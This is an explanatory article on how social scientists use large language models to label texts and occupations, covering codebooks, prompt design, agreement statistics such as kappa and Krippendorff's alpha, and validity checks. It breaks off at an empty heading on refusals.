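# Language models as annotators in social-science research: their errors, and what these do to evidence about AI and work

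## How a language model is used to label data for research

Annotation, or labelling, turns raw material into data for social research. A person reads a newspaper article, an open survey answer or a job description, applies written instructions, and records a category or a score. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of this work. These models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting how the text they receive is likely to continue. Political scientists use them to label speeches, social media posts and news reports. Economists who study AI and work use them to label occupations and tasks, such as preparing a tax return, usually by how much AI could speed up the work.

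The rater is the person or model that assigns the labels. Researchers use the labels in averages and regressions, as they would prices or head counts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched leading journals for papers that used a language model as a measuring instrument and found 27, all from 2023 to 2025. These papers most often used the model's output in their main analysis, where a labelling error is an error in the central evidence.

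### One job from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether newspapers criticise the government less after a military coup. Criticism of the government is the construct, the concept the researcher wants to measure, and the researcher must define it before measuring it. *Measuring Media Criticism with ALC Word Embeddings* (Barrie, Ketchley and colleagues, 2025) defines criticism for a study of millions of Arabic-language news articles. The definition includes reports of events aimed at the leader, such as protests; editorials that blame the leader or the government; and second-hand criticism, such as a quotation from an angry citizen. The study used an older method, which measures how closely the leader's name is associated with words of support or opposition, but any rater could use the definition.

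A definition of this kind is the start of a codebook, the written definitions and rules that tell raters how to label. The rest of the codebook covers cases the definition leaves open. Barrie and colleagues count a bare report that a protest took place as criticism, but a stricter researcher might not. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a story about a corrupt provincial mayor, or one in which a spokesman rebuts a charge that the paper never printed. Each decision changes the final number. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore recommends tying every point on a scale to concrete examples. Many researchers don't publish their codebooks, though. The replications in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) relied on codebooks reconstructed from the published articles, because most of the original studies had not released theirs.

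Next the researcher rewrites the codebook as a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt usually has a fixed part, which contains the definition, the permitted labels and the answer format, and a changing part, which contains the article. For the coup study, the labels might be 1 if the article criticises the national government under the codebook's rules, 0 if it does not, and "unclear" if the text leaves the matter open. A short program sends the prompt to the model once for each article.

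*The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) prints in full the prompt used to build a daily index of geopolitical risk from three American newspapers, covering 1960 to 2025. A keyword search first cut 8.5 million articles to 4.6 million. The economists then sent the headline and first 2,000 characters of each remaining article to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their prompt defines geopolitical risk (wars, escalations, major terrorist attacks, tensions between states) and describes five bands on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its rules for borderline cases, films, books, anniversaries and obituaries score 0 unless they mention current risks, and elections and protests score 0 if they have no consequences across a border.

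Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given everything in the prompt, and builds its answer from the probable ones. The answer is therefore a prediction of how the text is likely to continue, and it may not be the correct label. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word or fragment is. Researchers who label data usually set it to zero so that the same article gets nearly the same answer every time, but some newer models do not offer this setting.

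The researcher still has to turn the model's reply into a value in a column. Without a required format, a model asked for a score from 0 to 2 may return several paragraphs of reasoning with the score at the end, or "two" in one reply and "2" in the next. The researcher can write a program that searches the reply for the label. A tidier solution is structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format, such as one whole number from a permitted list. Some replies contain no label because the model refuses or breaks the format. Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined explained how labels were extracted from replies. Among the papers that mentioned refusals, one team discarded the posts that had triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until it got a number. In the coup study, if the harshest articles are the ones that trigger the filter, discarding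 them would lower the measured level of criticism even though the newspapers were no less critical.

The result is a table with one row per article, holding an identifier, the newspaper, the date and the label. The researcher then fits a regression, here a very simple one:

critical = a + b × after + error

"Critical" is the 0 or 1 the model assigned, and "after" is 1 for articles published after the coup. The share of critical articles before the coup is a, and the change in that share is b. If 30% of articles were critical before and 18% afterwards, b is −0.12. This is the downstream estimate, the result reported in the abstract and perhaps in newspapers. The table doesn't show which labels were for clear cases and which were for doubtful ones.

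### What the models replaced

Before language models, researchers' options for labeling data included trained coders and crowd workers, and every option had drawbacks. Trained coders, often research assistants, study the codebook, label the same items separately and discuss their disagreements. Their work is careful, but Haider et al. (2026) note that it is hard to scale even to thousands of articles. Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, are quicker but have less training.

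Dictionaries, which are lists of keywords, cost almost nothing to run and anyone can inspect them, but they ignore context. The keyword index that Iacoviello and Tong set out to improve gives an article that mentions "the war on inflation" the same weight as one about the war in Ukraine. A trained classifier is a statistical program that learns the categories from examples. It can handle context better than a dictionary, but people must label a new set of examples for each construct.

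A language model can label data from instructions alone, so researchers don't have to supply training data, and each label now costs very little. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, produced 963,151 labels for about $152 while testing eight models. They estimate that a researcher could label 100,000 tweets on four variables for under $50 with a mid-priced model, by putting 25 tweets and all four questions into each request. Earlier studies had also found that models matched or outperformed human coders on several standard text tasks.

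In their lecture *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that some jobs may still need a large upfront investment in good training data and a customised model before cheap labelling can begin. Where an ordinary model does well enough, they see the difficulty shifting to justifying the choice of one measure, since a researcher can now produce many plausible versions of it in an afternoon.

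### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated labelling gives the same answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. Validity requires some reliability, because a rater whose answers change from one day to the next cannot be measuring anything precisely. But a rater can give consistent answers and still fail to measure the intended construct.

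Fang and colleagues used a freely available language model to score how specific students' study goals were in a set of conversations, from 0 (vague) to 2 (fully spelled out). They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed to make the model's answers repeatable. On ten conversations, it matched the expert scores three times and was exactly one point too high the other seven. Its explanation for one of the high scores called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", which shows that it was also raising the score for measurability and actionability. Educational researchers treat these as separate qualities. Rerunning the model with these settings would have reproduced the same mistake. Improving the prompt, which had barely defined specificity, raised agreement with the experts from 0.22 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

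A label can be factually correct and still be invalid. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short invented texts about ordinary people, some of whom had the names of celebrities. The models were told to label each person's occupation as stated or clearly implied in the text, and the right label was "cannot determine" when the text gave none. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for celebrity names than for made-up names. Of all the unsupported labels on occupation, age and country that it took from memory, 98.6% were correct about the celebrity. Those labels would pass a check against an encyclopaedia, but they were invalid because the variable was meant to record only what the text contained.

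Some errors come from the codebook. Dell and Rambachan distinguish whether a written definition captures the concept from whether the rater applies it correctly, and even a flawless rater can ensure only the second. In a simulation, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that an incomplete codebook biased the final estimate even as the model's labelling error approached zero.

### Measuring agreement

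Researchers measure a rater's errors by comparing its labels with labels they trust more, on a sample of the same items. For example, Iacoviello and Tong quote error rates for the old keyword index of geopolitical risk. Scaled to 10,000 newspaper articles, those rates give the following counts.

| | Truly about geopolitical risk | Not about it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule flags the article | 261 | 69 | 330 |
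| Keyword rule passes over it | 251 | 9,419 | 9,670 |
| Total | 512 | 9,488 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rater catches, here 261 of 512, or 51%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the rater wrongly labels as cases, here 69 of 9,488, or 0.7%. Percent agreement is the share of all items on which the rater and the trusted labels agree, here 261 plus 9,419 out of 10,000, or 96.8%. Iacoviello and Tong give the keyword index a "Type-I error rate" of 21%, which is the same 69 errors divided by the 330 flagged articles instead of the 9,488 non-cases.

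An agreement of 96.8% sounds excellent for a rule that misses half of what it is looking for. The reason is that true cases are rare. A rater that labelled every article "not about geopolitical risk", without opening any of them, would agree with the trusted labels 94.9% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes this free credit. The commonest version, Cohen's kappa, is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement:

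κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The keyword rule flags 3.3% of articles, and 5.12% are true cases. By chance, both labels would be "yes" on 0.033 × 0.0512 of the articles and "no" on 0.967 × 0.9488 of them, so p_e is about 0.919. Kappa is then (0.968 − 0.919) / (1 − 0.919), or about 0.60. The rater that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0.

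Kappa combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, so a value of 0.60 could come from either. The difference may matter a good deal in a study of change over time, so kappa is best read alongside sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

Kappa also measures agreement between people. Two trained research assistants who labelled the tweets that Pipal and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.88 on whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, but only 0.63 on its stance on an American law about platforms' liability. When trained people disagree that much, researchers cannot reasonably expect a model to match either of them perfectly.

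### Labels that can be checked and labels that cannot

For texts, a careful human reading can still serve as the standard, because the evidence is on the page and two people who disagree about an article can check it again against the codebook. Sometimes they will find that the model was right and the person wrong, or that the rule allows both readings and needs rewriting. Dell and Rambachan point out that this kind of checking gives authority to an explicit criterion that others can inspect and dispute, rather than to humans.

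Researchers also label tasks by whether AI could do them. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the labels behind the best-known scores are based on whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. Researchers then add up the task labels into a score for each occupation. Reading a task description more carefully does not settle the label, because the description leaves out what the software can do, how good the result has to be, and how workers actually spend their time. A timed experiment could settle it for one task and one model, but there are thousands of tasks, and the models keep changing.

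*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) used both human annotators and GPT-4 to produce its AI exposure scores, and said of these sources that "none should be considered the definitive ground truth". Its annotators knew language models well, but the paper concedes that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores conjecture because nobody can yet compare them with evidence. A high kappa between a person and a model is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are correct for exposure scores than for news articles. It shows that the two agree, but both could be wrong in the same direction.

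The closest thing to a check is to have a model do the work and ask people in the occupation whether the result would be acceptable. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, used a survey with 45,796 such ratings by workers to test 33 set-ups in which a language model did the rating instead. Most set-ups were moderately good at picking the better of two responses. Their estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while workers in the matching occupations accepted 61.1%. Even the workers' ratings cover less than the exposure rubric does, because a worker can accept one piece of output without judging whether the job would take half the time.

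## How closely model labels match those of human coders

Researchers began comparing model labels with human labels on a large scale in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to label 6,183 English tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, framing and stance on an American internet law. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did the same tasks, and accuracy was measured against labels from trained research assistants. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

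Two runs of the model also gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, while different trained assistants agreed with each other 79% of the time and different crowd workers 56%. The model's figure measures only how often it repeats its own labels, so a model that made the same mistakes in every run would score 100%.

In a study first released in 2023, Ziems and colleagues tested 13 models on 25 English benchmarks (public datasets with accepted labels). On the 20 classification tasks, the models reached fair agreement with people but did not beat the best fine-tuned models, which get extra training on human labels for a single task. On the other five tasks, which involved writing summaries or explanations, the tested models' texts matched or exceeded the human-written reference texts in quality.

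Some researchers doubted that these results would carry over to ordinary research projects. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, argued that accuracy depends on the prompt, the texts and the difficulty of the concept, and that this will remain true as models improve. They concluded that every project needs its own check against human labels. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) added that a model may have been trained on public benchmarks, including their answers, and based its own test on 27 tasks from 11 non-public datasets. It also warned that errors in automated labelling are likely to be correlated. Different crowd workers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but one model can repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset.

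### Newer models against students and experts

Bermejo and colleagues set a harder task than labelling tweets. They took 210 full-length Spanish news articles about a 2012 programme that paid off town halls' debts to suppliers. For each article, the rater had to list and count the municipalities mentioned, decide whether the article criticised the municipal government, and identify who was criticising whom. The researchers and an assistant labelled every article twice and settled disagreements by discussion. Their two rounds agreed on whether there was criticism in 91% of articles. They agreed on who was making it in only 73% of the articles that contained criticism.

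The researchers then compared four models with 146 students at a Spanish university, who each read three articles for course credit. All four models scored higher than the students on every task, though GPT-3.5-turbo's lead was not statistically significant on the task of identifying who was making the criticism. The better half of the students roughly matched GPT-3.5-turbo but scored below GPT-4-turbo and two Claude models. Labelling the full set cost between $0.20 and $8.53 per model. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers from April 2024 agreed more with each other than with its answers from October 2023 or August 2025, so the same prompt can produce different data after the company updates the model.

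*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) reports the broadest test. OpenAI funded the work, employs one of the three authors and employed another during the research. The paper first compares GPT-5's scores with average human ratings in three datasets where several people had rated each item: expert ratings of countries' political institutions, ratings of how formal English sentences are, and ratings of how polite online comments are. The correlations were about 0.71 for institutions, 0.78 for formality and 0.55 for politeness.

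People also disagree about politeness, so a correlation of 0.55 is hard to judge by itself. The economists therefore measured how well each human rater matched the average of the other raters, and compared this with how well the model matched the human average. Across 23 variables, GPT-5 did better than the typical human rater on 13, worse on three, and about the same on seven. They concluded that the model is "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators".

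That conclusion is weaker for text, because only two of the 23 variables involved reading a passage. GPT-5 beat the typical human rater on one, politeness, and did worse on the other, formality. The other 21 variables came from the dataset on political institutions, where the model received only a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and had to rate features such as press freedom from what it already knew.

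For their largest test, which used texts, Asirvatham and colleagues searched a public repository of about 317,000 datasets, kept 338 with human labels, and drew from them more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an article is about sport. The best models had a median accuracy of 0.85, and for the middle half of tasks accuracy ran from just over 0.7 to nearly 0.95. On the task at the tenth percentile, accuracy was around 0.5 or a little higher, about what random guessing would give. Accuracy also tended to be lower on tasks that the model itself rated as harder, so a researcher can get some warning before labelling anything.

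### High agreement, low alpha

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) reached a much gloomier result. They relabelled the texts from 14 published political-science studies with 15 models, producing more than 300 million labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters and uses the same scale:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected from label frequencies)

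Methodologists commonly recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 for agreement between coders. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the studies' original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. When Yang and colleagues reran the original analyses with the models' labels, the estimate changed sign or statistical significance in 37% of cases.

Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.41 comes from the choice of measure. A second set of 14 political-science studies shows this, because its human coders were compared with each other on both measures. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students (Nakamura, Tan and Yean) separately labelled 100 texts from each study. The table gives their agreement with one another on half of the concepts.

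| Concept to identify in the text | Average agreement between two coders | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 86.0% | 0.64 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.38 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The coders agreed more often on commercial issues than on finance, but their alpha was much lower on commercial issues, because alpha compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If a share p of all labels is "yes", two labels picked at random will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The figures for commercial issues imply that only about 9% of labels were "yes", so chance would produce disagreement on about 16% of texts. The coders disagreed on 10%, not much less. For finance, about 26% of labels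 were "yes", so chance would produce disagreement on about 39% of texts, but the coders disagreed on only 14%.

An accuracy of 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Asirvatham and colleagues also report a high average F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly labelled non-cases, so rare categories cannot explain all of their result. When a category is rare and there are only 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha a good deal.

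Model error also explains only part of Yang and colleagues' low alphas. Yang (2025) notes in a public summary of the paper that people produced some of the original labels and trained classifiers produced the others, and that both make mistakes.

### Explicit evidence and latent concepts

Models agree best with people when the explicit wording of a text settles its label. Yang and colleagues found high agreement on tasks of this kind and low agreement on tasks that require inference. The doctoral students also mostly agreed with one another on whether a text was about fiscal policy, but did no better than chance on whether its rhetoric was emotive. Emotive rhetoric is a latent concept, which a reader has to infer from the text as a whole. Bermejo and colleagues cite a study by Bojić and colleagues (2025) in which 33 trained people and several models labelled 100 short texts. Agreement on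 sarcasm was only 0.25 among the people and the same among the models.

Rewording a definition also matters more for some concepts than for others. Asirvatham and colleagues worded the definition of each of ten attributes in 100 ways that were meant to be equivalent, and had the model rate 300 passages from State of the Union speeches. The average correlation with ratings made without any definition was 0.99 for focus on foreign policy but 0.64 for anger towards the other party. They suggest that the correlation for anger was lower partly because angry passages were rare.

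They ran a similar test on the rest of the prompt, rewriting it in 100 styles that included mock-archaic English and text-message slang. The correlations with their standard prompt ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, and they concluded that wording hardly matters. But *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that on interpretive tasks, prompts with the same meaning gave noticeably different labels. The two results are hard to compare because *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* counts how often two prompts give the same label, whereas a correlation stays at 1 even if one prompt adds ten points to every score. Such a shift doesn't affect comparisons between scores from the same run, but it can change the results of a study that counts every speech above 50 as populist.

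Models can label some abstract concepts well. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) used them to label the roles that policy documents assign to fathers. The texts were not in English and were full of legal and political jargon, but the models did as well as people when given the kind of instructions that human coders get.

Clearer instructions also helped human coders agree. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their codebook for identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, rules for what to include and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders. Two small, older models did worse with the new codebook, apparently because it was more complex. When a model seems to label a latent concept badly, the reason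 may often be that the codebook doesn't make clear what the concept includes.

### Memory and shortcuts

A model can also match human labels because it memorised them in training. Asirvatham and colleagues tested for this by comparing accuracy on datasets posted before and after each model's training data ended. If models were recalling the answers, accuracy should be lower on the newer datasets, but the researchers found no significant drop for any model. Some datasets may have been online elsewhere before the posting date, though they saw little sign of this in the samples they inspected.

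A different risk is that the model uses a shortcut, such as rating a speech as pro-environment because the speaker sounds left-wing. To test for this, the economists had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour politicians in Britain that left out the environment, then made a second version of each with a pro-environment paragraph added. The average pro-environment rating was 93.5 with the paragraph and 2.2 without it, while the left-wing rating barely changed. They repeated the test on reports about business regulation in American counties, with the environmental passages removed. The rating for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, even though the reports still named each county and the model could have inferred the county's rules from its politics.

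These results are good evidence against crude shortcuts but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because GPT wrote the artificial speeches and chose which passages to remove from the county reports. If GPT fails to recognise some kinds of environmental content, it will miss them both when removing passages and when rating the reports.

### Human coders as the standard

These comparisons depend on which people supply the labels. The models beat crowd workers by a wide margin and students by a smaller one. On the three tasks where the Spanish study could compare exact matches, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the experts' final labels at least 70% of the time, a common minimum for human coders, but the experts had agreed with each other somewhat more often than that.

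Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically be treated as correct when a person and a model disagree. They compared 13 models with three doctoral students, all working from the same codebooks. On the seven concepts where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven concepts, the students' average fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also agreed with the students less often on texts that divided the students. In the more reliable studies, the models matched a student's label on about 89% of texts where the other two students agreed, and on about 66% where those two disagreed.

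Yang and colleagues' low alphas show that models agreed poorly with the original labels, but given this result, educated people with only a written codebook would probably agree poorly with them too. That does not show that models are good enough. The three students had no training on the codebooks and never discussed hard cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. An alpha of 0.61 is also well short of 0.8. Matching the students' reliability is a modest achievement on half of these concepts and close to useless on the other half.

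Some of the human labels may come from chatbots, because a crowd worker or student who codes at home can paste the text into one, and a chatbot will pass most attention checks. If many coders did this, a study of agreement between people and models would partly be comparing models with models, and would make the models look better than they are. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, for whom they disabled copying and pasting and ran checks for bots. These workers agreed with the students much less than the recent models did, so it is unlikely that many of them had a good model do the work.

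### When the model is right and the coders are wrong

Agreement statistics only measure how often a model and a human coder disagree. To find out whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong or the codebook allows both answers, researchers need evidence from outside the labels.

Some labels, such as a politician's party, can be checked against the record instead of against human judgement. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, asked GPT-4 and human coders to identify a politician's party from a single social media message, using messages from 11 countries. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, against 86.0% for the majority vote of expert coders. If the experts' labels had been the standard, many of the model's correct answers would have counted as errors.

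For most concepts there is no such record, but researchers can test whether a measure predicts what it should. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate policy positions from political texts. The estimates correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys, which the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2026) describes as close to the agreement expected between two separate expert surveys. Statistical models of government formation also fit the data better with these estimates than with hand-coded positions. That favours the language model over the hand coders, unless its estimates reflected information in its training data about which parties had governed together.

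One way to avoid this problem is to use outcomes that became public only after the model's training. Asirvatham and colleagues had a model search the web for material on each American county and rate how willing residents were to borrow money. The ratings closely tracked county credit scores that researchers released later. The model could still have guessed residents' willingness to borrow from what it knew about a county's income, so this test does not fully separate what the model read in the material from what it inferred.

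When no outside evidence exists, someone has to read the disputed texts again. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the texts they disagree on to people, since those texts tend to divide human coders too. If a clearer rule settles the dispute, the codebook was at fault. But this procedure misses texts that every model mislabels in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues also advise researchers to begin by labelling a small random sample by hand, which gives them a chance of finding such errors.

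## When the model measures a different concept from the one named

One of the studies that Desai and colleagues audited asked a model "Is the following post offensive?" and told it to answer 1 or 0, without defining "offensive". A research assistant given the same instruction would probably ask, for example, whether swearing among friends counts, or a cruel remark in polite words. The model instead labels every post using a boundary it learned in training, which the researcher never sees. If that boundary differs from the one the researcher had in mind, the labels measure a different concept.

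Prompts like this are common in leading journals. Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers from eight journals and audited 27, which contained 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the concept was named in a word or short phrase and not defined. Seven tasks had a dictionary-style definition, and only four had a definition that set out what to include and exclude.

There is evidence that models bring their own definitions to labelling tasks. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then compared each explanation with the definitions behind six sets of human-labelled posts. One of those definitions covers any disruptive behaviour in online games, while the definitions of hate speech require an attack on someone's identity. Models tended to label a dataset more accurately when their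 explanation was closer to its definition (a partial correlation of 0.41, from 54 pairs of model and dataset). A model's accuracy on "toxicity" therefore depends partly on which definition the test used.

### Four definitions of a protest

*What is a protest anyway?* compares the definitions of protest in four codebooks that researchers use. They are ACE, from a programme for extracting information from text; ACLED, from a hand-coded dataset on armed conflict and protest; CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events by machine; and the codebook of the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

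| Event in the news | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protests alone | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Protesters turn violent | Yes | No | Yes, as a riot | Yes |
| Workers go on strike | Yes | No | Yes | Not recorded |
| People protest online | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

Suppose a region has 40 large peaceful marches, 10 violent protests, 10 one-person protests and 20 strikes in one year. ACLED's rules give 40 protests, CCC's 60, ACE's 70 and CAMEO's 80. The next year there are 30 marches and 60 strikes, and the numbers of violent and one-person protests stay the same. The protest count falls from 40 to 30 under ACLED's rules but rises from 70 to 100 under ACE's.

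None of the four definitions is the correct one, but a given study may need a particular one. *What is a protest anyway?* gives the example of a political scientist who believes that large peaceful protests make other people more willing to oppose the government. This researcher has to exclude violent events because they may put voters off. The paper's warning about incomplete codebooks is based on a simulation in which peaceful protests slightly raised the outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it, and a codebook that did not mention violence grouped the two together.

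### Whether models follow the definition they receive

The obvious remedy is to put the full definition in the prompt. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested how well this works with three real codebooks, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the policies in party manifestos. They rewrote each category in a standard form with a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what does and does not belong, and sometimes examples. They gave the whole codebook to small open models and asked for the label that best fitted each text.

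Three of the four models could usually name the right category when given its definition verbatim from the codebook. Applying the definitions to new texts was harder. In one test, Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and inserted a remark about supporting elephants into some documents. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the rule and the remark are present. The two models given this test did badly. Both were also less accurate when neutral codes such as "LABEL_1" replaced the category names, so they had been relying partly on the names.

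One manifesto sentence called for more spending on education. Mistral-7B, one of the two models, classified it as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones helped Mistral-7B. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With only the category names, F1 was 0.29. Adding the one-sentence definitions lowered it to 0.20, but the full codebook, with its clarifications, examples and a reminder of the answer format, raised it to 0.53. Desai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that detailed definitions sometimes reduce performance, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. It covered one small model and one codebook, the definitions that lowered F1 were only one sentence long, and the most detailed prompt scored highest.

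Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, later tested a model about ten times larger on the same three datasets, with mixed results. The codebook raised its F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on Pakistani violence and from 0.44 to 0.49 on manifestos. On American protests, F1 was essentially unchanged, at 0.66 without the codebook and 0.65 with it.

A codebook can raise accuracy without the model following its rules, because the definitions and the category names usually point to the same label. To see which of the two models used, Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to the wrong name, so that the description of a march might appear under "rally". On American protests, Mistral-7B kept to the name's original meaning in 55.8% of cases and followed the written definition in 10.75%. The larger model kept to the name in 57% of cases and followed the definition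 in 24.5%, on a smaller sample. Extra training on human-labelled examples raised accuracy on the original codebook, but mostly made the models keep more firmly to the original meanings. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) also found that richer codebooks improved the coding of political events but did not ensure that models followed the rules.

Swapping names is an artificial test, and a person who found a march described under "rally" might reasonably assume a misprint. The test shows whether a model follows the name or the definition when the two openly conflict, but definitions can still have some influence. When Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted but the models' confidence scores did not fall, so a researcher could not have spotted the mismatch from the scores. Even prompts with the right definitions and examples corrected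 only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task.

Most of these tests used open models released in 2023 and 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may follow definitions much more closely. Researchers can easily check their own model by replacing the category names with neutral codes and counting the labels that change.

Sometimes the written definition is the problem. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled many cases in conversation without writing the answers down, so a model wouldn't have them either.

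Tai and Li find the categories a model confuses most and read five to ten examples of each confusion. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model's label is wrong, and if it clearly supports the model's label, the human label is suspect. They rewrite the codebook only when the rule is unclear and they can clarify it without changing the concept. In both codebooks they tested, the new wording reduced the targeted errors on held-out texts.

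### Kinds of validity evidence

Desai and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measure captures the intended concept. Suppose a website stops moderating its comments, and a researcher wants to know whether users then abuse each other more. A model labels 200,000 comments as abusive or not. The table applies these kinds of evidence to this case.

| Kind of evidence | Check on the abuse labels | What could still be wrong |
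|---|---|---|
| Convergent (agreement with another measure) | Two trained people label 500 random comments, and the researcher calculates chance-corrected agreement | The people and the model may misread a vague definition in the same way |
| Face | The researcher reads 50 comments with each label and asks whether the overall share looks plausible | Plausible mistakes get through |
| Predictive | Users should have reported the "abusive" comments more often | Users also report spam and opinions they dislike |
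| Hypothesis | Anonymous accounts should post more abuse, if that is what theory predicts | The theory may be wrong |
| Discriminant | The model should not flag friendly comments that contain swear words | It may confuse abuse with something else, such as political anger |
| Content | The labels should catch threats, slurs and sarcasm as well as plain insults | The researcher may have left out a form of abuse |

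A model that detects swearing instead of abuse could still do fairly well on most of these checks, because abusive comments often contain swear words, users report them, and anonymous accounts may swear more. The discriminant check is most likely to expose the mistake, because it uses comments that contain swearing or abuse but not both. A similar check on AI exposure scores would test whether they measure anything beyond desk work in general.

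Hypothesis evidence can also become circular. If researchers are testing whether abuse rose after moderation ended, they cannot also use a rise in abuse labels as proof that the labels measure abuse. They need to check the labels against a different prediction, preferably one that earlier work has confirmed with other measures.

In the audit by Desai and colleagues, eight of the 50 tasks had no reported validation. One paper labelled headlines for four concepts and checked only the one most central to its research question. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of validation. All but three or four of the 42 were checked for agreement with another measure.

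Some of those agreement checks were weak. Five papers did not report how well their human coders agreed with each other, and some comparisons used small samples, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. If 4% of posts belong to a category, a random sample of 50 will contain about two, which is too few to estimate what share of the category the model misses.

### Agreement with an unvalidated tool

In 16 tasks, researchers compared the model's labels with the output of other software, sometimes alongside human labels. A common choice was LIWC, which counts words from ready-made lists, such as words that express anger. Seven papers treated LIWC or a similar off-the-shelf tool as the standard, and for at least some tasks, five of them did not check whether the tool measured their concept in their texts.

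Agreement of this kind proves little because both tools can make the same mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, 100 contain swear words, and 30 are in both groups. A word list flags the 100 comments with swear words. A model that detects swearing instead of abuse flags the same 100. The two agree on every comment, so kappa is 1, but each has missed 70 of the 100 abusive comments, and 70 of its 100 flags are wrong.

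Disagreement with an unvalidated tool is also hard to interpret. If the model had labelled all 1,000 comments correctly, it would have disagreed with the word list on 140 of them, and a researcher who trusted the list would have counted these as the model's errors. Desai and colleagues note that researchers who built or customised their own tool did check it on their task. People seem to trust a ready-made tool more, although nobody designed it for their study.

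### Refusals and discarded answers

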